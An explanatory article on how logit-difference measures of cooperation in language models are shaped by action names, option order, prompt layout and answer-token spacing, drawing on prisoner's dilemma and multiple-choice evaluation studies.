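# How Prompt Format and Answer-Token Choice Affect Logit-Difference Measures of Cooperation in Language Models

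## What a cooperate-versus-defect logit difference measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers study how these models act when one party can gain at another's expense, partly because people have begun to use them to negotiate and deal with third parties. A common method is to describe a game from economics to the model, ask for a move, and compare the model's scores for two possible answers, such as "Cooperate" and "Defect". The logit difference is the score for the cooperative answer minus the score for the other, so researchers treat a positive value as a leaning towards cooperation and a negative value as a leaning towards defection. But the difference also depends on things that have little to do with cooperation, such as which words stand for the two actions, which action the prompt lists first, and how the prompt is laid out.

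### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave their models the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
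|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. The other player faces the same payoffs, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

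The exact payoffs do not matter much. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, give the general form as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Whether the players meet again matters more, because defection is the rational move in a single round but, as Chan and colleagues note, not necessarily in a game that repeats without end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos took their internal measurements from prompts that included an invented history of 5 to 24 earlier rounds, so their results describe a model's leaning partway through a repeated game rather than in a first meeting with a stranger.

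### From next-token scores to a logit difference

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes one raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

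Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software generates each token by drawing from these probabilities, often after dividing every logit by a number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads them across more tokens.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and hold a conversation. Its developers supply a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end, but researchers can leave it out. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell human writing from machine writing, prompted instruction-tuned models both with their chat templates and in plain text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not use the template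 when they read their models' scores.

To take the measurement, the researcher ends the prompt at the point where the model should state its action, runs the model once, and looks up the logits of two answer tokens, the tokens whose scores count as votes for the two actions. Then

LD = z(cooperate) − z(defect)

The meaning of this number comes from dividing the softmax formula for one token by the formula for the other. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

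P(cooperate) / P(defect) = exp(z(cooperate)) / exp(z(defect)) = exp(LD)

The logit difference (LD) is the log-odds of the cooperate token relative to the defect token, LD = log[P(cooperate) / P(defect)]. At 0, the two tokens are equally probable. At +1, the cooperate token is about 2.7 times as probable as the defect token, and at −1, the defect token is about 2.7 times as probable as the cooperate token.

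Adding a constant k to every logit does not change LD, because (z(cooperate) + k) − (z(defect) + k) = z(cooperate) − z(defect). Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, give this as one reason for choosing the measure. They add that LD does not depend on the softmax denominator, which can vary unpredictably from prompt to prompt. For the same reason, LD can be computed from log-probabilities instead of logits, which is convenient with commercial models that may return only a short list of the most probable tokens. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used such lists.

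Many papers report a probability instead. The two-token probability is the probability of the cooperate token after rescaling so that the two answer tokens sum to one:

p = P(cooperate) / [P(cooperate) + P(defect)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

Inverting this gives LD = log[p / (1 − p)]. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report a two-token probability of 0.393 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which converts to log(0.393 / 0.607), or about −0.43. Their two larger models have positive logit differences.

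| Model | Two-token probability of "Cooperate" | Logit difference | Odds, cooperate to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.393 | −0.43 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.589 | +0.36 | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.821 | +1.52 | 4.59 |

These conversions are slightly rough because each published probability is an average over many prompts, and the logit difference of an average probability is not quite the average of the logit differences. For any single prompt, though, the two scales always give the same direction and ordering, so *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports both, with neutral points of zero for the logit difference and one half for the probability.

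Neither scale measures how much probability falls on the rest of the vocabulary. A model that puts 0.6 on "Cooperate" and 0.3 on "Defect" has a logit difference of 0.69, and so does a model that puts 0.0006 and 0.0003 on them and will almost certainly write something else. The answer mass, which is the total next-token probability on the answer tokens, distinguishes these cases. In the clinical study it averaged at least 0.999 for every model, so the problem did not arise. *Represented but misread* found a lower answer mass in some conditions and excluded those below 0.3 from its statistical comparisons.

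### Where the measure came from

Researchers used the logit difference in circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a network that carry out a given task, before anyone applied it to cooperation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one. Across 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's absolute probability averaged only 49%, so that measure alone would understate how reliably the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.

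Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the logit difference with other measures. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. They recommended the logit difference because it cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally. They also found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In one set-up, the probability of the right name had already fallen to 0.03, so such a component could lower it by at most 0.03. Probability detected only one of two such components, while the logit difference detected both.

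Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make a more basic argument in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The model computes its logits from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Apart from a final normalisation step, each component therefore adds some amount to the logit difference. Contributions to a probability don't add up this way, because the same change of 2 in a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can grow because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, and that damage that merely flattens the model's output can look like improvement. They advise checking the two answers separately.

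Wang and colleagues drew their names at random, so "Mary" was the right answer in some sentences and the wrong one in others, and a general bias towards "Mary" would tend to average out. The cooperation measure lacks this safeguard because the word "Cooperate" stands for the cooperative action in every prompt. If a model is biased towards the word itself, averaging over such prompts will not remove the bias. The prompts also have no right answer that would reveal the error.

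### What the measure offers over sampled choices

An alternative to the logit difference is the cooperation rate, the share of sampled, complete answers in which the model chooses the cooperative action. This rate is closer to what a user would see, but it is coarser and takes more computation. A logit readout needs only one forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) and no program to interpret the reply. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for checking statements about images that uses logit readouts to save time, avoid replies that a parser cannot handle, and distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

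Reading the next-token distribution also removes sampling noise. If a model's true cooperation rate on a prompt is 39%, a hundred sampled answers estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while the distribution gives it exactly. The rate may still differ considerably on another prompt, and sampling more answers would not reduce that variation either.

The size of the logit difference matters most when the model makes the same choice on every prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model, "Defect" scored higher than "Cooperate" on all 100 of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma prompts. Recording only the top choice would show total defection, yet the average two-token probability of "Defect" was only 0.607. Probabilities can also hide shifts. In Shi's (2026) study of moral judgments, *Rule vs. Consequence*, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of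 the test items, so real shifts barely changed it. Adding 1 to a logit difference raises a two-token probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises one of 0.010 only to 0.027.

The choice between probabilities and logit differences can change which part of an intervention appears to have the larger effect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos added a fixed vector to the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter model at increasing strengths. The probability of "Cooperate" rose from 0.393 with no addition to 0.821 at strength 10 and 0.974 at strength 15. The first ten units of strength therefore raised the probability by 0.43, nearly three times the 0.15 added by the last five. The corresponding logit differences are −0.43, +1.52 and +3.62, and on this scale the last five units had a slightly larger effect than the first ten. The model's free-running text had visibly degraded by strength 10, so neither measure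 describes a model in normal use.

The cooperation rate can be measured for any model, even when its logits are unavailable. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) read logits directly from models with downloadable weights and used repeated sampling for closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the rate depends on the temperature, because sampling at temperature τ replaces LD with LD/τ. A model with a logit difference of −0.43 that always answers with one of the two tokens would cooperate in 39% of samples at temperature 1, in 35% at 0.7, and never at 0. Anything the model writes before its answer, including reasoning, can also affect the rate.

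The two measures need not agree. When sampled at temperature 0.7, the 8-billion-parameter model of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cooperated in 2% of rounds, far below 35%. However, those runs used the chat template and asked for an immediate one-word answer, while the logit readings came from plain-text prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't directly test whether the readout predicts behaviour under matching conditions.

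### What goes into the number

A logit difference is a sum of several influences, and only one of them is the thing researchers usually want to know:

observed LD = stance + label preference + position preference + template effect + interactions

Every term is in logits and is positive when it favours the cooperate token. Stance is the model's leaning towards one action after the effects of label, position and wording have cancelled out. Label preference is a pull towards one label, whatever action it stands for. Position preference is a pull towards the option listed first or last in the prompt. The template effect comes from the prompt template, the fixed wording and layout into which the researcher inserts the payoffs, the history and the question. Interactions are combined effects that the separate terms miss, such as a position preference that is stronger with one pair of labels than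 with another.

The word "stance" follows Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who separates a model's stance on a moral dilemma from the pull of the answer word, its place on the page and the act of approving as such. Other work has used sums of the same kind. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) treats the probability of an option letter as the product of a prior for the letter and a preference for the option's content. In log-odds the product becomes a sum:

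LD = log(prior ratio) + log(content ratio)

Its prior mixes label and position, since A normally comes first. Buchanan and Foster, whose models chose between investment portfolios, fitted the equation

Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η

where Δu is the logit of A minus the logit of B, Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected return and in a measure of risk, η is the error, and α is a constant pull towards the first option, labelled A. In *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) the logit of an option is a content term plus a position term, c_i + b_j. That report calls the additive model an approximation, which is the reason for keeping an interactions term here.

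A single measurement gives only the sum of five unknown terms. If a model has a stance of +0.6, a label preference of −0.7 and a position preference of −0.4, and the other terms are zero, the observed difference is −0.5, and a reader would conclude that the model leans towards defection. Reversing the order of the two options changes the position term to +0.4 and the total to +0.3, so the same model now appears to lean towards cooperation. A researcher can cancel such terms by systematically swapping labels and positions, which requires more than one prompt in one layout.

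How often this happens depends on the size of the stance. Buchanan and Foster found that their models' rankings of portfolios stayed fairly stable when the presentation changed, but the strength of preference did not, and this instability showed in choices only near indifference. A logit difference of +6 can keep its sign despite fairly strong label and position preferences, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's −0.43 could come from those preferences alone. Its prompts call the actions Cooperate and Defect and list Cooperate first, so a combined bias of 0.43 against that word and the first position, a factor of about 1.5 in the odds, would produce the same result in a model with no stance.

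## How the names of the actions change the result

A researcher can find out how much the word "Cooperate" contributes to a logit difference by changing the action names and keeping the payoffs the same. The usual names are not neutral, since "cooperate" implies approval and "defect" suggests betrayal or a fault in a product. Together they also identify the prisoner's dilemma, which textbooks and websites discuss at length, so a model may recognise the game from its action names and repeat the usual advice without working through the payoffs in the prompt.

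### From the named game to a disguised one

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared four instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Two copies of the same model played each other for 50 rounds at temperature 0.7, and each prompt asked for a one-word answer. The original prompt gave away a good deal. It contained the game's name, the description "Classic social dilemma" and the hint "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal". (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.)

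The researchers then altered this prompt one step at a time:

1. They removed the hint about the equilibrium.
2. They removed the game's name and presented a neutral "decision task" instead.
3. They replaced every payoff x with 2x + 1. The values 0, 1, 3 and 5 became 1, 3, 7 and 11, so defection remained dominant.
4. They replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

The table gives the cooperation rate of the first player in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs where they reported one.

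| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hint removed | 3 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 13 |
| Name removed | 51 ± 39 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 89 ± 16 |
| Circle and Square | 72 ± 32 | 52 ± 13 | 36 ± 29 | 47 ± 21 |

The three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100% of rounds when the prompt used the words Cooperate and Defect, but in only 36 to 52% when it used Circle and Square. The hint, the game's name and the size of the payoffs had little effect on how often these models cooperated.

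The 8-billion-parameter model behaved differently. Its cooperation rate was 2% in the named game and 72% in the disguised one, but the increase came while the actions still had their usual names. Removing the game's name raised the rate to 51%, and the rescaling raised it to 100%. The switch to Circle and Square then lowered it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that this model defected because it recognised the named game, not because it had worked out what the payoffs favoured.

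Each condition had only three to five sampled runs, and results in the disguised game varied widely between runs. The researchers also made one run per condition at temperature 0, where a model always gives its top-scoring answer. In the disguised game, Qwen2.5-72B then cooperated in every round, Llama-3-70B in 74% and Qwen2.5-32B in 8%. Some models still cooperated without the words, but removing them made the result depend heavily on how the software picks answers. Because the ladder has only one disguised version, we cannot tell a preference for cooperation from a preference for circles.

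### What the names do to the readout

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their two-token reading on all five versions.

| Labels | Two-token probability of the cooperative label | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate and Defect (four versions) | 0.359 to 0.393 | −0.58 to −0.43 |
| Circle and Square | 0.150 | −1.73 |

The action labels moved the logit difference by 1.2 to 1.3, while the hint, the name and the payoff scale together moved it by no more than 0.15. The logit difference stayed negative here, but a shift as large as the one from the labels, in the same direction, would turn Qwen2.5-72B's +0.36 into a clear leaning towards defection.

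The reading of −1.73 may have little to do with defection. The invented rounds in these prompts are all mutual defection, so the disguised version repeats the same shape in every round, and a language model tends to continue a repeated pattern. In six other games with neutral labels, the action repeated in the history had a probability between 0.85 and 0.93. The disguised game, with 0.85 on the repeated shape, fits that range. With the words as labels, the repeated action had a probability of only 0.61 to 0.64. The words therefore seem to weaken the effect of the history, which is an interaction between label and template.

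The model's cooperation rate also varied independently of its readout, which came from a different prompt. Across the four versions with the words, the cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%, while the readout hardly changed.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the source of the word effect with the logit lens, a technique that converts the residual stream after each layer into next-token scores, as if the model stopped there. In all four versions with the words, the probability of "Cooperate" rose late in the network, peaked at 0.93 to 0.95 at layer 29 or 30 (layers are numbered 0 to 31), and then fell. In the named game, the final layer alone changed the logit difference from about +3.0 to −0.43. They call the late rise a cooperative override and also found it in the base model, so instruction tuning did not create it.

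When the actions were named Circle and Square, there was no late rise. The probability of the cooperative label peaked at 0.993 at layer 8 and then declined steadily. In the six other neutral games, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first, regardless of the payoffs or how the model played. These results are good evidence that the late rise in this model requires action names like "Cooperate". They are weaker evidence about the cause, since either a general preference for the token "Cooperate" or a preference for cooperating could produce the same curve.

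### Random dilemmas with neutral names

One disguised game might be a special case, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs and randomly assigned the names Circle and Square to the actions in each game. Six of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant action but both would do better if neither took it. The table gives the cooperation rates in per cent at temperature 0.7. The second column, derived from the published payoffs, shows whether the players must choose the same shape or different shapes to cooperate.

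| Dilemma | Shapes in mutual cooperation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 95 | 39 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | Different | 2 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | Different | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Same | 31 | 35 | 11 | 0 |
| 5 | Different | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Different | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The three larger models, which had cooperated in every round of the named game, cooperated in 0 to 39% of rounds in these games. Qwen2.5-72B's cooperation rate fell the most, from 100% to 1% or less. The label for cooperation changed from one game to the next, so these results do not depend on a bias toward one shape, whereas the result from the single disguised game might.

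These results depend on more than the missing words. The same three models had cooperated in 36 to 52% of rounds in the disguised prisoner's dilemma, which has equally neutral labels. The random dilemmas have different payoffs, and four of the six require the players to choose different labels to cooperate, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma they cooperate by choosing the same one. The two Llama models cooperated much less in those four games than in the other two. A comparison of only six games is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the cooperation with neutral labels was a tendency to match the other player's label.

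### Swapping the payoffs under the names

A more direct test keeps the names of the actions but swaps their consequences. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) reports this test on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. In the standard version of the game, two prisoners serve one year each if both cooperate and three years each if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves five years. In the swapped version, "defect" has all the consequences of cooperating, and vice versa.

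A player who cares only about getting a short prison sentence in the current round should answer "defect" in the standard version and switch to "cooperate" in the swapped one. A player who wants the mutually better outcome should switch from "cooperate" to "defect".

Ong ran each combination 20 times and recorded the first move of a repeated game. He used three wordings: one that named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, one that dropped the name but kept "cooperate" and "defect", and one that called the actions X and Y. Each cell gives the share of "defect" (or Y) answers in the standard version, then in the swapped version.

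| Model | Named game | Name removed | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, immediate answer | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

In the named game, both models answered "cooperate" every time, even when the payoffs were swapped so that "cooperate" was the selfish choice. Counting that word as cooperation would therefore have wrongly shown perfect cooperation in the swapped game. When the actions were named X and Y, both models changed their answers with the payoffs and mostly chose whichever action was cooperative. The models therefore did not need the word "cooperate" to cooperate, and its presence kept their answers from changing with the payoffs.

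The swap also roughly separates the terms in the logit difference. Suppose the log-odds of X over Y equal the pull towards X plus the model's stance when X is the cooperative action, and the pull minus the stance when Y is. GPT-4o, answering immediately, chose X in 75% of the standard runs and 30% of the swapped ones, which gives log-odds of +1.10 and −0.85. Half their difference is the stance, +0.97, and half their sum is the pull towards X, +0.13. These estimates are crude because there were only 20 runs per cell, and the pull combines the effects of label and position because the question always offers "X or Y" in that order. The same calculation is impossible for the named game because shares of 0% have infinite log-odds, a problem that reading the logits directly would have avoided.

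Reasoning did not reliably help. When the prompt did not name the game, GPT-4o changed its answer in 70% of the swapped runs if it answered immediately, but in only 35% if it reasoned first. In its written reasoning, it identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma and then assumed that a lone defector would go free, as usual, although the prompt specified the opposite. The X and Y wording also replaced years in prison with dollars lost and called the game a "competition", so the action names do not account for the whole difference between the columns.

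### Stories, stronger words and bare letters

Names can also be more loaded than "cooperate" and "defect". In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) renamed the two actions "Cooperate fairly with the other person" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain" and kept the payoffs the same. In ten-round games between two copies of a model, this raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 percentage points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 2.2. The changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (−9.0) were not statistically significant. The new prompt also left out the game's name, so the stronger words may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change.

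Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger contrast in *GT-HarmBench*. They wrote 490 prisoner's dilemmas as realistic stories, with action names that suit the setting. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. They then presented the same games as bare payoff tables with actions called A and B. The share of games in which two copies of a model both cooperated fell from 98% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 59% to 0% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

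These stories show that a model can cooperate without seeing the word "cooperate", but the comparison removes the setting and the action names at the same time. It also adds payoff numbers, which have their own effect. When Cobben and colleagues kept the stories and only added explicit payoffs, the share of jointly best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a related game in which mutual defection is worst for both players.

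Some current models cooperate often even when the labels are neutral. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models with pairs of letters such as J and F or Q and X, choosing the pair at random for each trial and randomising the order of the options. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models did not all face the same opponents, so the ranking is approximate, but the labels cannot explain a range that wide.

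Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies. It never reached mutual cooperation in the bare single-round games of Cobben and colleagues, yet it cooperated 99 to 100% of the time in the first round of Affonso's ten-round games, which also had neutral labels. The most likely reason is that cooperation can benefit a player when the players will meet again. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) supports this reading by showing that models still respond to the situation when the labels are neutral. In its single-round games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, but six of them moved steadily from full defection to full cooperation as the stated similarity between the two players rose from 0 to 100%.

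### What each set of labels brings with it

No pair of labels is free of associations. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) used C and D, which barely hide the actions' meaning because they are the initials of "cooperate" and "defect" and the standard notation in game theory. A and B avoid that link, but A suggests a first choice or a top grade. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), A was the cooperative action in all four games and always came before B. A model that tended to choose A regardless of the action it named would have looked cooperative throughout. The study did not swap the labels and lists this as an unresolved question. Such preferences do occur. When *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) exchanged the two letters, the probability followed the letter rather than its position.

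Less common letters, such as J and F, have weaker associations with rank. Affonso also uses six pairs, which keeps any one letter's quirks from dominating the result. X and Y suggest unknowns in algebra, which may lead a model to treat the game as a calculation. Shapes have no alphabetical order, though a model may still prefer one of them. Colours need more care because red and green suggest stop and go.

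Neutral labels also don't stop a model from describing an action as cooperation. In one reply that Affonso prints, the model first says it will cooperate and then chooses "Option J", although the prompt labeled the actions only with letters. Ong noticed that GPT-4o worked out which of X and Y was the cooperative choice and called it cooperation. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, a study of a game about contributing to a common fund, reports that people given only the rules also bring their own associations, which vary more from person to person. A neutral prompt is therefore another framing to test and can't serve as a baseline for what the model "really" prefers.

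### Artefact or behaviour?

Researchers who treat the word effect as an artefact want to measure how a model responds to incentives. Ong recommends neutral, symbolic descriptions for this reason. His best evidence comes from swapping the payoffs, because neither of his models' answers reflected the consequences until the familiar vocabulary was removed. The bare games of Cobben and colleagues add support from newer models, which played the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time on average. In Chicken, where mutual defection leaves both players worst off, most models reached the jointly best outcome at least as often as before. The models therefore seem to have responded to the payoffs rather than simply defecting more in every game.

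But in older open-weight models, removing the words mostly failed to reveal a sound response to payoffs, which it should have done if the words were only hiding one. Across their 48 neutral games, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how far the players' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium, on a scale that reaches 2 when both players always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. The researchers conclude that a "word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence" suppresses equilibrium play. Their ladder supports the claim that words suppress it, at least for the larger models, but the results of their random games are evidence against ruling out missing competence.

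The opposing view is that the names of the actions are part of the situation. Outside a laboratory, choices rarely appear as a table of payoffs with unnamed rows, and an agent that negotiates for a customer will read about honouring an agreement or undercutting a rival. Such words affect people too. *Speaking the Same Language* (Zhong, Loewenstein and Murnighan, 2007) found that people cooperated significantly more in a prisoner's dilemma when the game, the choices and the outcomes had descriptive labels than when they had none. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) reviews similar experiments, including one in which people cooperated more in a "Community game" than in a "Wall Street game" with the same payoffs. It argues that theories of choice should include preferences about language as well as outcomes.

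Some of this makes sense in a repeated game, where a friendly name may lead a player to expect cooperation, and cooperating is then a good way to keep it going. A single round has no future cooperation to protect, so a name that changes the choice there must change something else, such as which social norm the player thinks applies. In a language model, the name may also just raise the score of a familiar token.

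The two views support different claims. If the words are an artefact, a positive logit difference shows only that the model ranks "Cooperate" above "Defect" in that prompt. To draw conclusions about how the model weighs its own gain against another's loss, a researcher has to vary the payoffs and show that the logit difference changes with them under several sets of action names. If the words are part of the behaviour, the logit difference measures the model's tendency to cooperate in situations that people describe with those words. The result does not carry over to situations described in other words, so a study of contract negotiations would need to use the words that negotiators use.

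Ye and colleagues judge a model's sensitivity to a prompt change by asking whether the change has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. If it does, the sensitivity is a condition on the claim. If it does not, the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the set-up. By this test, the difference between "defect" and "exploit" is a condition to report, while the difference between calling cooperation Circle and calling it Square is a nuisance to average out. Ong's swapped game is harder to classify, because a person might also misread a prompt that uses "cooperate" for the selfish choice. Still, a model that answers "cooperate" when this can send the other player to prison for five years has shown no concern for that player.

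## How spelling, spaces and synonyms of the answer change the result

After naming the actions, a researcher still has to choose which tokens to read. In most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), "Cooperate", "cooperate" and "Cooperate" with a space in front are separate vocabulary entries, each with its own logit. A tokenizer may also split the word into two or more tokens. A model may also answer "collaborate", which means the same thing but uses a token the researcher isn't reading.

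A logit difference between one token for each action ignores other spellings, spacings and synonyms of the answers. This doesn't change the result if the probability of those other forms divides between the two actions in the same ratio as the probability of the measured tokens. Otherwise the result shifts, and a weak preference can change sign.

Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, found a sign change of this kind in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. For one image and question, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a yes-minus-no logit difference of −0.234 when the researchers compared only lowercase "yes" and "no", but +0.156 when they used the highest-scoring spelling of each answer. The correct answer was "yes", which was also the model's generated reply.

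### Which token comes naturally next

Tokenizers for English usually attach a space to the word that follows it. In Llama 3.1, for example, the letter D is token 35 without a space and token 423 with one. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the natural next token includes the space. If it ends in "Answer: ", the space is already there, so only the token without a space fits.

The second prompt has a further problem. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls the partial token problem, which occurs when a prompt ends partway through what would normally be a single token. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model a text ending in "natural language processin". Almost any reader would add "g", but the model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training text, "processing" after a space was always one token, so the separate pieces "process" and "in" were evidence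 of a different word.

A space at the end of a prompt is also a partial token, because many tokens begin with a space. Xu and colleagues' main experiments concern Chinese, German and computer code, where it is hard to avoid ending a prompt partway through a token. In English, ending the prompt on a complete word with no space after it is generally enough to prevent this.

The natural form also depends on punctuation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a 2026 study of models trained to interpret other models' internal activations, looked for concept words such as "leaf" in Qwen3-8B's output. The form without a leading space is usually natural after an opening quotation mark, while the form with one may be natural in the middle of a sentence. The usual pairings for a cooperation prompt are as follows, with ␣ standing for a space.

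| The prompt ends with | Natural answer token |
|---|---|
| Answer: | ␣Cooperate |
| Answer:␣ | Cooperate |
| Answer: " | Cooperate |
| A new line | Cooperate |

### The leading-space experiment

Researchers have not agreed on whether to read the answer letter with or without a leading space. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found both conventions in published work and even within one widely used evaluation program. They compared the two on 15 open-weight models and six multiple-choice datasets. In one condition, the prompt ended with a space ("Answer: ") and they read the bare letters A to D. In the other, the prompt ended without a space ("Answer:") and they read the letters with a leading space.

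On MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions from 57 fields, all 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the answer letter's token. The gains were statistically significant for all models except Gemma 3 12B and the base version of Mistral 7B. The table gives the accuracy of four models in per cent.

| Model | Bare letter | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 |
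| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with the bare letters, and Qwen 2.5 72B came first with the spaced ones. No gain on MMLU exceeded 2.5 points, but on another dataset Qwen 2.5 72B improved by 11.7 points, from 63.3% to 75.0%. (The full results table lists this under TruthfulQA, while the text attributes it to HellaSwag.)

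With the original option list, Llama 3.1 8B did better with the spaced letter than with the bare letter, by 2.5 points. The bare letter is the same token as the letter that introduces each option in the prompt, so a model might find it easier to match the two. To test whether matching matters, the researchers put a space before each letter in the list, so that the spaced form matched instead. The spaced letter still did better, but its advantage fell to 1.4 points. Matching the list therefore can't explain why the spaced letter does better.

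The difference disappeared when the options were labelled with numbers. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 62.21% under both conventions, because its tokenizer has no single token for a space followed by a digit and encodes " 1" as a space and then "1". Both conventions therefore produce the same sequence of tokens, and the researcher reads the same "1" at the same point. If a tokenizer merged the space with the digit, the two conventions would again produce different tokens.

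### From accuracy to logit differences

Cooperation studies use the same kind of readout as these quizzes, so moving the space can change which answer scores highest and how far apart the answers are. In *Mind the Gap*, the average gap between Gemma 3 4B's confidence in its answers and its accuracy fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points when the answer letter's token included the space. Confidence here comes from the probabilities of the answer letters, so a change this large means that the model's relative scores changed along with its choices.

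The quiz results do not indicate whether a leading space favours "Cooperate" or "Defect" in a prisoner's dilemma prompt. Researchers have a reason to prefer the spaced token in a quiz because the questions have right answers, but a prisoner's dilemma has no right answer. The quizzes also compared single letters, whereas the two action words differ in how often they appear at the start of a sentence, in a heading or in the middle of a line.

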